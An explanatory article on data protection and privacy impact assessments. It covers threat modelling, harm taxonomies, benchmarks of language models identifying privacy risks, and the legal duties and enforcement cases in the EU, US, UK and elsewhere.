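Better evidence could change the answer. The school might show that bullies take younger children's cards or that a trial of cards had failed badly, but a preference for newer equipment would not be enough. The school would still have to consider other solutions, such as a PIN or a photograph on the cashier's screen, before it could call face recognition the least intrusive option.

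### Decision, publication and review

At the end of the template, the organisation decides whether to abandon the processing, approve it, approve it on stated conditions, or consult the national authority. It consults the authority if the residual risks are high and it wants to continue the project, or if national law requires it to.

One weakness is that the organisation's own scores largely determine whether an outsider ever sees the plan. The school's table no longer contains any high risks, so if the head teacher had accepted it without reading part 3 closely, the project could have gone ahead without any contact with the regulator. Scoring a risk's likelihood too low can therefore remove the check that might have caught the error. As a further check, Wright suggests that organisations send their reports to the data protection authority, which could review a random sample of perhaps 10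 per cent, so that every team has some reason to do the work properly.

The head teacher rejects the plan and records the decision in the template with one tick and an optional explanation. The explanation is worth writing because a future business manager may see the same demonstration.

The template only asks the organisation to state whether it intends to publish the DPIA or share it outside. The explainer says that publishing may be good practice for transparency, but warns against releasing sensitive details, for example about security. Wright wants organisations to post the report on their websites routinely, with confidential material blacked out or moved to a separate appendix. He notes that American federal agencies already had to publish their reports, with some exceptions, and that Canadian ones had to publish summaries. The school could easily publish its report, and parents who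 came to the meeting could then see what became of their objections.

An assessment also needs updating when the project changes. The template has a version log for this, and it lists changes in the processing, or in the organisation or society around it, among the reasons for doing a DPIA. Wright wants a third party to check whether the organisation carried out the recommendations because it is easy to accept them at the time and find reasons to drop them later, as the privacy advocate Nigel Waters has observed.

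The school buys cards. This is a new project with its own data, so the team does another threshold assessment, which takes much less time. By default, the card system would record every item a child bought, and a parent could look it up. The school does not need to know what each child bought, so it makes one change and sets the tills to store only the price.

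## How does an assessment foresee problems and turn them into design choices?

The school's team thought of stolen face templates and misuse of the till log without any special technique, but they learned that paying was not what slowed the queue only when the kitchen staff mentioned it. The problems a team foresees depend a good deal on who takes part. Wuyts, Sion and colleagues at the Belgian university KU Leuven say the result of a privacy threat analysis depends strongly on the analyst's experience. Assessors try to reduce this dependence with catalogues of threats, taxonomies of harm, scenarios and consultation.

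### Threat catalogues

A threat catalogue is a list of the ways a system can damage privacy. The best known is LINDDUN, which researchers at KU Leuven modelled on STRIDE, Microsoft's list of security threats. A team goes through each element of the data-flow diagram, whether a person, a process, a data store or a flow between them, and considers seven types of threat, whose initials spell LINDDUN. A "threat tree" for each type breaks it down into more specific causes.

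The definitions in the table come from *An Introduction to LIINE4DU 1.0* (2024), a technical note from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD). The examples come from the school's new card system as the supplier first offered it, with a record of every item each child bought.

| Type | Meaning | In the canteen |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Associating data or actions to learn more about a person or group | A term's purchases suggest a pupil's religion |
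| Identifying | Learning who someone is, through a leak, deduction or inference | The records show card numbers instead of names, but only one pupil buys gluten-free meals |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim or action to a person | The log proves that a pupil was at the till when he said he was somewhere else |
| Detecting | Deducing someone's involvement by observation | The parents' website responds differently to email addresses that have an account, so a stranger can find out whose child attends the school |
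| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much | The supplier keeps itemised records for years |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Not informing or involving people enough, or giving them too little power over their data | Parents don't know that the caterer sees the records, and cannot correct them |
| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | The school keeps the records of pupils who have left, against its own rules |

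Non-repudiation is an unusual entry on this list because computer security usually treats it as a benefit. A bank, for example, wants proof that a customer made a payment. Such proof becomes a threat when people need to be able to deny having done something, as voters and whistleblowers sometimes do. In most systems, the team can rule out this threat quickly.

Much of the work consists of ruling out problems that do not apply. In a worked example from NIST, the US standards institute, a laboratory sends a genetic sample to a technician. The analysts conclude that linking is the only type of problem that matters at this step. The technician is known for work on one disease, so the delivery could connect the sample to that disease. The analysts give a reason for dismissing each of the other types. For example, the donor has already given informed consent, and the sample has to stay identifiable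 for the work to continue.

Going through all seven types mainly helps a team consider threats it would not have thought of. According to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, only data disclosure and non-compliance are "top of mind" at most companies. Linking and detecting are easier to miss because each piece of data looks harmless and nobody has to break in. MDN's guide for web developers, *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, turns detecting into a question a programmer can answer in a minute: does the login reveal whether a user exists?

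A catalogue is much less help with threats it leaves out. The AEPD calls LINDDUN robust and mature but found that it concentrates on technical threats and may not fully cover people's rights and freedoms. The agency's own version drops non-compliance, on the grounds that nobody should model threats to an unlawful system in the first place, and adds inaccuracy, exclusion, data breaches and deception. Exclusion matters in the school example because a child whose card has run out of money may go without lunch. That is probably the worst harm the card system could cause a child on an ordinary day, and a team could miss it while working through LINDDUN's seven original types.

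Threat catalogues also become outdated as technology changes. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) extends LINDDUN's list because its designers did not have generative AI in mind. A language model can memorise personal details from its training text and repeat them to strangers, a risk that a diagram of where data is stored and how it flows doesn't show well.

### Taxonomies of harm

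Daniel Solove, an American law professor, published a taxonomy of privacy in 2006. He had argued earlier that people fail to define privacy because they look for one feature common to everything the word covers. Solove, in *Daniel Solove's Taxonomy of Privacy*, explains that the article sets out what the "different yet related things" are. There are sixteen, in four groups:

- **Information collection:** surveillance and interrogation.
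- **Information processing:** aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use and exclusion.
- **Information dissemination:** breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation and distortion.
- **Invasion:** intrusion and decisional interference, which means interfering in someone's private decisions.

Enterprivacy Consulting Group's chart *A Taxonomy of Privacy* illustrates secondary use with the US government's use of census data, collected to apportion seats in Congress, to find and intern people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. Its example of exclusion, which here means keeping people out of decisions about their own data, is a company that secretly uses customers' call histories to reorder its telephone queue. Its example of increased accessibility is a court that makes its proceedings searchable online without removing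 personal information. This last example is a useful prompt because a project team can easily assume that information that is already public carries no further risk.

These are problems with the handling of information or with intrusions into someone's life, and they are distinct from the harm the person then suffers. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) lists seven kinds of harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. Several problems can lead to the same harm. Separating problems from harms helps an assessor because the sensitivity of the data can be a poor guide to the damage. For example, a workplace address would rank near the bottom of most lists of sensitive data. In one of the paper's cases, a man asked a data broker, Docusearch, for the address of Amy Boyer's employer. The broker hired someone to telephone her and get the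 address by lying. The man went to her workplace and killed her.

Citron and Solove wrote their list to persuade American courts to recognise more kinds of harm, so it stays fairly close to what a court might accept. Chapman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Legal Lens*, compared both lists with 369 incidents that 151 Americans described in an online survey. Most of the harms were intangible ones, fear and a loss of psychological safety. Many of the incidents did not fit Solove's sixteen categories, even though the survey had shown people his definitions first, which probably steered them towards his categories. The survey cannot show how common each harm is in the population. The researchers acknowledge that they count more experiences as harms than legal scholars would.

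Their result still makes severity hard to score. The school's scale runs from passing nuisance to permanent harm, and a child who feels watched at lunch every day for five years does not fit easily anywhere on it.

### Scenarios and the people affected

A team can start from the system and use a catalogue to look for threats, or it can start from the harm. *Privacy Impact Tree Analysis (PITA)* describes a method in which the team lists specific scenarios where the system causes or contributes to a privacy harm, ranks them early, and concentrates on the worst.

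In one possible scenario for the school, a father who has lost custody still has the password to the parents' website. He sees that his daughter now buys lunch only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and works out which days she spends at her mother's new address, near another school. The system is working as designed and he is using an account the school gave him, so someone checking the website's data store for threats might well overlook him. The scenario also suggests a remedy, which is for the office to close an account when custody changes.

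Scenarios suit chains of events like this one, which run through several parts of an organisation and depend on a particular person's circumstances. They can also describe harm that nobody intends. But a team writes only the scenarios it can imagine, and it may spend an afternoon on a vivid one about a stalker when that time would have been better spent on wrong charges.

The people affected can supply stories the team would not have imagined. Pupils know they lend each other cards, and a child on free meals knows which message on a till screen would be humiliating. But few parents would work out on their own that a list of lunches can reveal a child's religion, so the team has to explain what the data can show before asking for views. The people with the most to lose may not come to a meeting, and some of them will not want to explain their situation in front of other parents.

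Without this information, a team tends to fall back on its employer's concerns. The 24 professionals interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) saw DPIAs as focusing on risks to the organisation rather than to the people whose data it holds.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these techniques work better when the team knows more about the system, but by then the system is harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easiest to change early on, when its effects are still hard to predict. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

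Before the school signs a contract, it can choose any supplier and any settings, but it can only guess whether teachers will want to use the log to find truants. Two years later it will know, but by then the attendance office may rely on the log, and the school will have paid for the tills. Software engineers face the same problem. Wuyts (2015) notes in *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* that when engineers try to add privacy requirements late, these often conflict with earlier design decisions.

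Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, and the effects of a single project are often easier to foresee. Thousands of schools already use canteen cards, so this school can call one of them to ask what effects appeared later. The dilemma is most severe for a system nobody has used before.

The usual way to assess a project whose details are not yet settled is to repeat the assessment as it develops, as Hong Kong did at four phases of its identity card project. The team settles the large questions early, such as whether to have a central database, and examines the details once they exist.

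Repeating an assessment takes time. Student teams in Wuyts's research spent about 33 hours on average on the first three steps of LINDDUN. Four rounds at that rate would take 132 hours, although later rounds should go faster because the diagram already exists. A team that expects another review can also put off an awkward question until the answer no longer makes a difference. If an assessment starts late, as practitioners say many do, repeating it will not restore choices the team has already lost.

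Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For personal data, this usually means collecting less. If the school stores only prices and later finds a good reason to store items, it can change a setting and lose only the earlier records. But it cannot take back item records that have leaked. So a team that is unsure of its forecast has reason to collect less, even if it thinks a leak is unlikely.

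### From a forecast to a design

A forecast is useful to a designer only if it is specific. "Data may be misused" could lead to almost any measure, and in practice it tends to lead to encryption and staff training. If the forecast is instead that "teachers may search the till log for truants", the designer knows to look at the log. The AEPD similarly argues that threat modelling lets people choose remedies for a particular scenario instead of generic ones.

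In 2014, the Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman sorted the possible remedies into eight privacy design strategies. Four concern the data: minimise, hide, separate and abstract (which he first called "aggregate"). The other four concern how the organisation behaves: inform, control, enforce and demonstrate. Each can be applied in the canteen.

| Strategy | Foreseen harm | Design change |
|---|---|---|
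| Minimise | Years of purchases reveal a child's health or religion | The tills store the price and not the item |
| Hide | Someone who finds a lost card learns whose it is | The card carries a random number and no name |
| Separate | Canteen staff learn which families are poor | The office keeps the list of free meals, and the till receives only a balance |
| Abstract | The caterer profiles individual children while planning menus | The caterer gets daily totals for each dish |
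| Inform | Parents discover by accident that an outside company handles the payments | The sign-up form names the company and explains what it receives |
| Control | A family cannot challenge a wrong charge | Parents can see charges and dispute them online |
| Enforce | Teachers use the log to check attendance | The software gives teachers no access to it |
| Demonstrate | Old records survive because nobody checks | The system records each deletion, and the data protection officer checks the record every term |

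The strategies can conflict. If the tills store only the price, the school reduces one harm but makes another slightly worse, because a parent who disputes a charge of £4.60 cannot find out what the child is supposed to have bought. The school could reasonably compromise by printing a receipt, or by keeping the list of items for a week and then deleting it. But the team has to notice the problem first, and it is more likely to if it considers all the foreseen harms together instead of choosing a remedy for each separately.

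Safeguards also differ in how much they depend on people's later behaviour. A future head teacher could reverse a rule that keeps teachers out of the log with one instruction to the supplier, but nobody can search purchases that the tills never recorded. For the most severe harms, it is therefore usually better to change the data first and rely on rules for the remaining risks.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

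In *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991), Ralf Buckley compared predictions in environmental impact statements with monitoring data from the finished projects. The predictions precise enough to test were, on average, 44 per cent accurate. They were less accurate where the damage turned out worse than predicted.

A similar audit of PIAs would be harder. An inspector can measure the pollution in a river, but people often never learn that someone has misused their data. Successful mitigations also make predictions harder to check, because if the school blocks access to the log, nobody will find out whether teachers would have used it. And a likelihood score of 3 out of 4 does not predict any particular number of incidents, so hardly any outcome could prove it wrong.

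Researchers have mostly measured whether assessors find the same threats as experts, which is easier to measure. Wuyts had teams of students apply LINDDUN to a system for reading and controlling utility meters remotely. The teams' average precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 0.71. Their average recall, the share of the threats present that they reported, was 0.56, so they overlooked nearly half. No team correctly reported the one "detecting" threat, which was that an outsider could notice an alarm sent by a particular household. Even so, 73 per cent of the students believed they had found all the important threats.

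Wuyts and a teaching assistant graded the reports, counting omissions against LINDDUN's own threat trees, so the recall figure does not account for threats missing from the catalogue itself. To look for such threats, Wuyts gave the same system to three privacy researchers who did not know LINDDUN. They found 13 threats that two experts in the method had missed in a careful LINDDUN analysis, but together missed 11 of the 22 threats the experts had found.

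All three noticed that someone could infer new facts from data already available, a threat LINDDUN did not list. Each also found a different threat from excessive data. Wuyts added both subjects to the catalogue, and excessive collection now comes under data disclosure, so the figures apply to an older version of the method.

Three people are too few for statistics, but only three threats appeared on all of their lists. The most senior researcher was the only one to consider harms to society, while the other two concentrated on individual users and on different parts of the system. If competent people differ this much, a high score for agreement with one of them would not show that an assessor had found most of what could go wrong.

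### Can software make the forecasts?

The same difficulty affects the largest test of automated assessment so far. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) collected 499 PIAs published by five US federal agencies, to test whether a language model given the description of a system would find the risks that the agency had found. The description had to be separable from the agency's analysis, because otherwise the model could simply read the risks there. Only 73 of the documents qualified, 70 of them from the Department of Agriculture and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The 73 documents contained 451 passages stating a risk and 831 stating a mitigation.

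Five models each listed up to ten risks and ten mitigations per system. Another model, GPT-5.5, decided which of them matched the agency's, with instructions not to accept a match when in doubt. The researchers scored the lists with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agency identified ten risks and a model lists eight, four of which match the agency's. Precision is 4 out of 8, or 0.5, and recall is 4 out of 10, or 0.4, which gives an F1 of about 0.44. F1 falls closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot score well by listing only one obvious risk or by listing every possible risk.

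The best model, GPT-5.4 mini with instructions to reason step by step, scored 0.40 for risks and 0.42 for mitigations. The researchers also scored the agency's real analysis of one system as if it were about another, randomly chosen system. This gave about 0.19 for both, which is about half the best model's scores and roughly what a model could get by repeating phrases common to most PIAs.

The models missed 30.5 per cent of the risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91.2 per cent of those about barriers to seeing, correcting or challenging one's records. These rates pool all five models, so the best one may have done better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models recognise widely discussed security problems more reliably than problems further downstream. Another possible reason is that a description of a system mostly covers what is there, so models may not notice that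 it lacks a way to complain.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet suitable for automating formal PIAs, but their experiment supports this only for small models. Four of the five models tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the fifth was the "mini" version of GPT-5.4. The researchers used the full GPT-5.4 to extract the risks from the documents and GPT-5.5 to mark the answers, but tested neither. In the one direct comparison of size, between two versions of Qwen2.5, the larger scored 0.10 higher on risks with a plain prompt but only 0.03 higher with step-by-step instructions.

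The scores also measure agreement with an agency's assessors, so a model lost points if it listed a real risk that the agency had overlooked. The documents contain 95 statements that some aspect of a system posed no risk. The benchmark cannot show whether those statements were right, or whether any of the 451 risks led to harm.

Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, examined 56 threat models from six tools. The tools did particularly badly on threats that take expertise to find. Prompting and the underlying model's reasoning ability contributed about equally to the differences between tools, so stronger models should help. Organising the work differently may also help. Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026), in *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, had several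 models take part in a simulated workshop using LINDDUN GO, a version of LINDDUN for groups, and found that this can make the results more accurate and complete.

In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to help the designers of AI products think of risks and plan mitigations. One practical reason to keep people involved is that a model in a test like PIA-Bench has only the information that somebody has written down.

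## When does the law require an assessment, and what happens if it is missing or poor?

The school in the canteen example had to assess its face recognition system because the GDPR applied. Elsewhere, it might have been free to buy the cameras without an assessment. Laws that require assessments differ on which projects need one and who gets to see it. They differ even more on what happens to an organisation that skips the assessment or does it badly.

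### The duty in the GDPR

Under the EU's 1995 directive, organisations had to notify the national authority of most of their processing. The GDPR replaced this duty with Article 35 on 25 May 2018. According to Rijo, the controller now has to show that it has done the necessary work instead of asking permission.

The duty applies before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 35 names three situations that always qualify:

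- An organisation uses automated processing, including profiling, to evaluate people systematically and extensively, with legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank that lets software refuse loans is an example.
- It processes special categories of data, such as health or biometric data, or criminal records, on a large scale.
- It systematically monitors a publicly accessible area on a large scale, for example with a network of street cameras.

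None of the three situations clearly covers the school. Face templates are biometric data, but 1,200 pupils may not count as "large scale", a term the regulation does not define. A school canteen is not open to the public, and charging a child for lunch is hardly a significant legal effect. Outside these situations, the controller must judge for itself whether the risk is high.

To help with that judgement, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the EDPB, adopted guidelines in October 2017 with nine criteria. The examples here are illustrations:

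| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | An insurer rates drivers from their phone data |
| Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | Software rejects a claim for benefits |
| Systematic monitoring | An employer records what staff do on their screens |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | A clinic stores the results of genetic tests |
| Large-scale processing | A phone company keeps its customers' locations |
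| Matching or combining datasets | A tax office compares returns with bank records |
| Data about vulnerable people | A nursery films the children |
| Innovative technology | An office opens its doors by face recognition |
| Processing that stops people exercising a right or using a service | A lender screens applicants before offering a contract |

The school's cameras passed the usual threshold of two criteria. The cards that replaced them probably meet only one, because they involve children but use familiar technology and store little data. Under the guidelines, one criterion can be enough to require an assessment. Counting the criteria is quick, but it gives all nine the same weight, so a team still has to consider how serious each one is in its own project.

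Each national authority must publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA, and may publish a second list of processing that doesn't. The British list of processing that requires one includes online advertising, tracking across several devices and list brokering (the trade in people's contact details). In September 2018 the EDPB issued 22 opinions on draft national lists, asking some authorities to add entries and others to remove processing that did not present a high risk.

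Article 35(7) sets the minimum content of a DPIA:

1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures planned to deal with those risks.

The EDPB's template expands on these four elements. The controller must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and review the assessment at least when the risk changes.

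If a high risk remains after mitigation, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the national authority before it starts processing the data. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in a complex case, and can use its ordinary powers, including a ban on the processing. This is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring a licence. Failing to carry out a required DPIA, or to consult, can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is the lower of the regulation's two levels of fine, and the maximum for breaking its basic principles is twice as high.

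### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. The changes to Article 35 mostly concern the lists of processing that does and does not require a DPIA. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB would have to develop EU-wide versions of these lists, along with a common template and methodology.

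The dispute has been over who controls the lists. In the Commission's version, the EDPB would have drafted them and the Commission could have altered them before adoption. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed common lists in February 2026 but wanted the EDPB to control them, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, largely gives them what they asked for. The EDPB would publish both lists within nine months of the new rules taking effect and review them at least every three years. National lists would stay valid until the EDPB's lists are published. The list of exempt processing, now optional, would become compulsory. The text also refers to the lists in the GDPR's separate rule on designing systems to protect data, so they would affect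 organisations that do not carry out a full assessment.

The amendments would replace only the paragraphs on lists and templates. The high-risk test, the three named situations and the four minimum elements would stay as they are. An organisation would have less room to argue about whether a familiar kind of project needs a DPIA, but it would do much the same work in the DPIA.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) concentrate on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports, so the May wording on assessments may have changed since. The European Parliament had still not agreed its own position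 a month after the member states agreed theirs. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped it would do so in the first quarter of 2027, but a parliamentary adviser expected it to take longer (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026). In March, EU leaders had called for agreement on all the pending packages by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, progress note, 2026).

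The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law with a similar name, has moved much faster. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the EU confirmed compromise text on Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that member states' representatives confirmed the deal on 13 May 2026. The law has been in force since July. It amends the AI Act but does not change Article 35 of the GDPR.

### American federal agencies

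Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies, but not companies or state governments, to conduct a PIA before they develop or buy information technology that handles information in identifiable form. Agencies must also conduct one before they start a new electronic collection of such information from ten or more people, not counting federal employees.

The Act has no high-risk test, so a mailing list and a fingerprint database can both need a PIA, though the agency is supposed to match the depth of the work to the system. The lack of such a test helps explain why American agencies have published so many PIAs and why Clarke found most of them thin. The PIA has to cover what information the agency will collect, why, how it will use and share the information, what notice and choice people will have, and how it will keep the information secure. The Act doesn't require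 the agency to consult the people affected.

The agency's chief information officer, or an equivalent official, reviews the PIA. The agency then publishes it "if practicable", but can withhold all or part of it for security reasons or to protect sensitive information. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, issues the guidance and receives copies of PIAs for systems that need funding. No independent privacy regulator takes part. The officials who should insist on a PIA work for the same president as the appointees who may want a system quickly.

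Outsiders have found the duty hard to enforce. The Act doesn't give individuals a right to sue over a missing PIA, so they have to use the general law on unlawful agency action and show that the failure harmed them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued on this basis over a presidential commission's collection of voter data in 2017 and over a citizenship question planned for the 2020 census. It lost both appeals in Washington because it lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury of its own. In the first case, the court reasoned that section 208 protects individuals by making agencies think about privacy, and does not give the public a general right to information. The court found that the missing PIA had not injured EPIC, which was not a voter.

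The duty was tested again in early 2025. According to Unbreaking's *Data Security*, a timeline kept by critics of the administration, staff of the new Department of Government Efficiency developed a system on 27 January for emailing the whole federal workforce, without following the required privacy procedures. A lawsuit followed the same day. The court opinion on FindLaw describes the plaintiffs as two executive branch employees and five other people with government email addresses. The five may have joined because of the exclusion for federal employees. The plaintiffs alleged that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the system, had at first ignored section 208 altogether.

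OPM completed a PIA on 5 February, nine days after the lawsuit began, when the system was already in use. Later that month the judge refused a temporary order against the system because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to have standing. The PIA described replies to the emails as voluntary, but on 22 February OPM used the system to ask employees to list five things they had done the previous week, and Elon Musk announced that he would treat silence as a resignation. The lawsuit seems to have prompted the PIA, but the PIA came too late to influence the system's design and soon became a poor description of how the government used it.

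Opponents of other federal data projects have relied more on the Privacy Act of 1974. In an April filing published by the advocacy group CREW (2026), plaintiffs challenging the overhaul of SAVE, a federal system for checking people's immigration and citizenship status, argue that the government broke the Act's substantive restrictions and its rules on computer matching, which give a court a stronger basis for a ruling than a missing assessment does.

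Section 208 can still help a defendant. EPIC's *Brief for Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), filed in August, supports a state resisting the Justice Department's demand for its unredacted voter list. EPIC argues that the demand violates both the E-Government Act and the Privacy Act. Because the government brought this case, the state does not face the obstacle that defeated EPIC in 2017.

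Old PIAs can also serve as evidence, because they let outsiders compare an agency's published rules with its later conduct. In litigation over access to systems at the Department of Health and Human Services, court papers cite the department's 2017 PIA for a payment system that holds grant recipients' social security numbers. The papers describe how the department gave a newly arrived official administrator access on his second day, and use the PIA to help show who was supposed to have access.

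### Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and others

Treasury Board policy, not the Privacy Act, requires Canada's federal departments to carry out PIAs. The Canadian requirement is distinctive because departments routinely send completed PIAs to an outsider, the Privacy Commissioner, as well as to the Treasury Board's staff. They also publish summaries. The commissioner can comment and recommend changes but does not approve or reject projects. Quebec goes further, with a statute that requires companies as well as public bodies to assess new information systems that involve personal data.

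In Australia, a code that took effect in July 2018 requires federal agencies to do a PIA for every "high privacy risk" project. The code does not apply to companies. Agencies don't have to publish their PIAs, but they must keep a public register of them. A journalist or campaigner can therefore check whether a PIA exists for a particular project and ask for it.

The United Kingdom kept Articles 35 and 36 in its own law after leaving the EU, but it has a separate duty for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, quoted in the High Court's *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, requires an assessment to include a general description of the processing, the risks, the measures to address them and the safeguards. It omits the assessment of necessity and proportionality that Article 35(7) requires of other organisations. The police must meet similar tests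 under human rights law, but a force that follows only section 64 could produce an assessment without asking whether it needs the technology.

Several other places have adopted a version of the duty. In Brazil, the data protection authority can demand an assessment from a controller, though by November 2026 it had not issued detailed rules. Virginia has required companies to assess targeted advertising and profiling since January 2023, and California's rules on risk assessments took effect in 2026. Many American companies therefore have a duty under state law that is closer to the European one than to section 208.

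### Three Spanish fines

The Spanish authority, the AEPD, has penalised three prominent organisations over assessments of biometric systems:

| Organisation | System | Fault in the assessment | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaLiga, the professional football league | Biometric entry to fan stands | Missing | €1 million |
| FC Barcelona | Face and voice recognition for updating members' records | Inadequate | €500,000 |
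| Aena, the airport operator | Face recognition at eight airports | Incomplete and not detailed enough | About €10 million |

FC Barcelona's case is the most instructive of the three because the club had done some of the work, producing the risk assessment that rated 14 of 17 risks low. In 2023 it ran an online campaign to update its membership census, using what datenschutz notizen's *Spanish AEPD v FC Barcelona* calls facial and voice recognition systems. The club has roughly 143,000 members, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*.

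The AEPD found that this was not an adequate DPIA and that the club had therefore broken Article 35 before it processed anyone's data. *GDPR lessons from the €500k fine against FC Barcelona*, by the compliance company VinciWorks, explains that the document looked like a DPIA but was not one in substance, and that regulators expect real consideration of risks and alternatives. A table of scored risks, however accurate, supplies only the third of the four elements in Article 35(7) and can't show why a club needs its members' faces or voices to confirm who they are.

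The AEPD also considered whether the club had broken Article 9, which restricts the use of special categories of data, but it closed that part of the case. The whole fine, about €3.50 per member, was therefore for the assessment. Regulators can punish a poor DPIA without proving that the processing was unlawful or that anybody suffered harm.

Aena's system scanned passengers at security, bag drop and the boarding gate, according to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025). That article says Aena carried out no DPIA, while Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* says Aena's DPIA was incomplete and not detailed enough. The second account is probably more precise, and it fits Spain in English's *Aena to challenge €10 million facial-recognition fine from Spain’s data watchdog* (2025), which reports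 that Aena had not *completed* the required assessment. The Spain in English article also says that a DPIA must demonstrate necessity, suitability and proportionality.

The AEPD also ordered Aena to suspend the system. For a company of Aena's size, the suspension may well matter more than the fine, because passengers go back to showing their documents and the equipment stands idle. A system can also be suspended without a fine. In January 2020, a Catalan mayor issued a decree suspending the town hall's biometric signature system until the impact assessment was done, according to a case file of the Catalan Data Protection Authority.

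Aena is challenging the penalty in court as disproportionate and insists that no security incident or data leak has ever occurred. That may help it argue for a smaller fine, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the DPIA, because the absence of a leak doesn't show that an airport needs facial recognition to check boarding passes. The EDPB's two risk tables are meant to prevent this confusion between security failures and harms caused by the design.

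Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics* reports that LaLiga's system dates from the 2015/2016 season, when Spanish authorities were trying to reduce violence and racism in stadiums. That was before the GDPR applied. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Liga Nacional de Fútbol Profesional* records that the AEPD imposed the fine in December 2024, so a good purpose and several years of use did not excuse the missing assessment. LaLiga disputes the fine.

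These cases show that a fine is possible, but they are a poor guide to how likely one is. All three come from the same authority and involve biometric data, which the law firm CMS identifies as a focus of the AEPD's most relevant cases in 2025. An organisation with a weak assessment of something less conspicuous, such as a customer database, has less reason to expect a fine.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

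In the leading British case, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's trial of AFR Locate. This system used cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and it almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match. Bridges argued that the system violated data protection and equality law, as well as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

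In 2019 the High Court accepted the DPIA the police had written. The court would find a failure only if the controller had approached its task on a footing that was "demonstrably false, or in a manner that is clearly lacking". Judges using this test look for an obvious error or an obvious lack of effort, and don't redo the assessment.

On appeal, Bridges's lawyers alleged three deficiencies in the DPIA, including that it did not deal with the risks to freedom of assembly and expression, since people may stay away from a protest if cameras will identify them. The Information Commissioner's barrister added further criticisms. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's conclusion on the DPIA, but for a narrower reason.

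The judges had first found that the rules governing AFR Locate left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The interference with private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires. The police had written the DPIA on the basis that Article 8 was not infringed, so they had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or set out measures to deal with the risks from this excessive discretion, both of which section 64 required.

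The fault was therefore a mistaken premise, and the police would have made the same error in a longer document. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, the use of the system was proportionate because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. So a DPIA can be unlawful even when the judges approve of the balance between benefit and harm.

The case shows why a DPIA should examine the rules around a technology as well as its data flows. A diagram of AFR Locate would have looked reassuring, with each image received, compared and promptly deleted, but it would not have shown that an officer could add almost anyone to the watchlist. The police also lost on a separate equality ground because they had not done enough to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or for people from ethnic minorities.

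The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, but it awarded no damages and imposed no fine. Bridges needed a campaign group's support, two hearings and nearly two years to get the declaration.

### Does compulsion produce better assessments or more forms?

The case for a legal duty is that the organisations with the most intrusive plans have the least reason to volunteer. An assessment costs money, delays the launch and may turn up reasons to stop. If it is voluntary, careful organisations will do it and careless ones, which need it most, won't. OPM had a legal duty and still produced its PIA only after a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to have moved faster without the duty.

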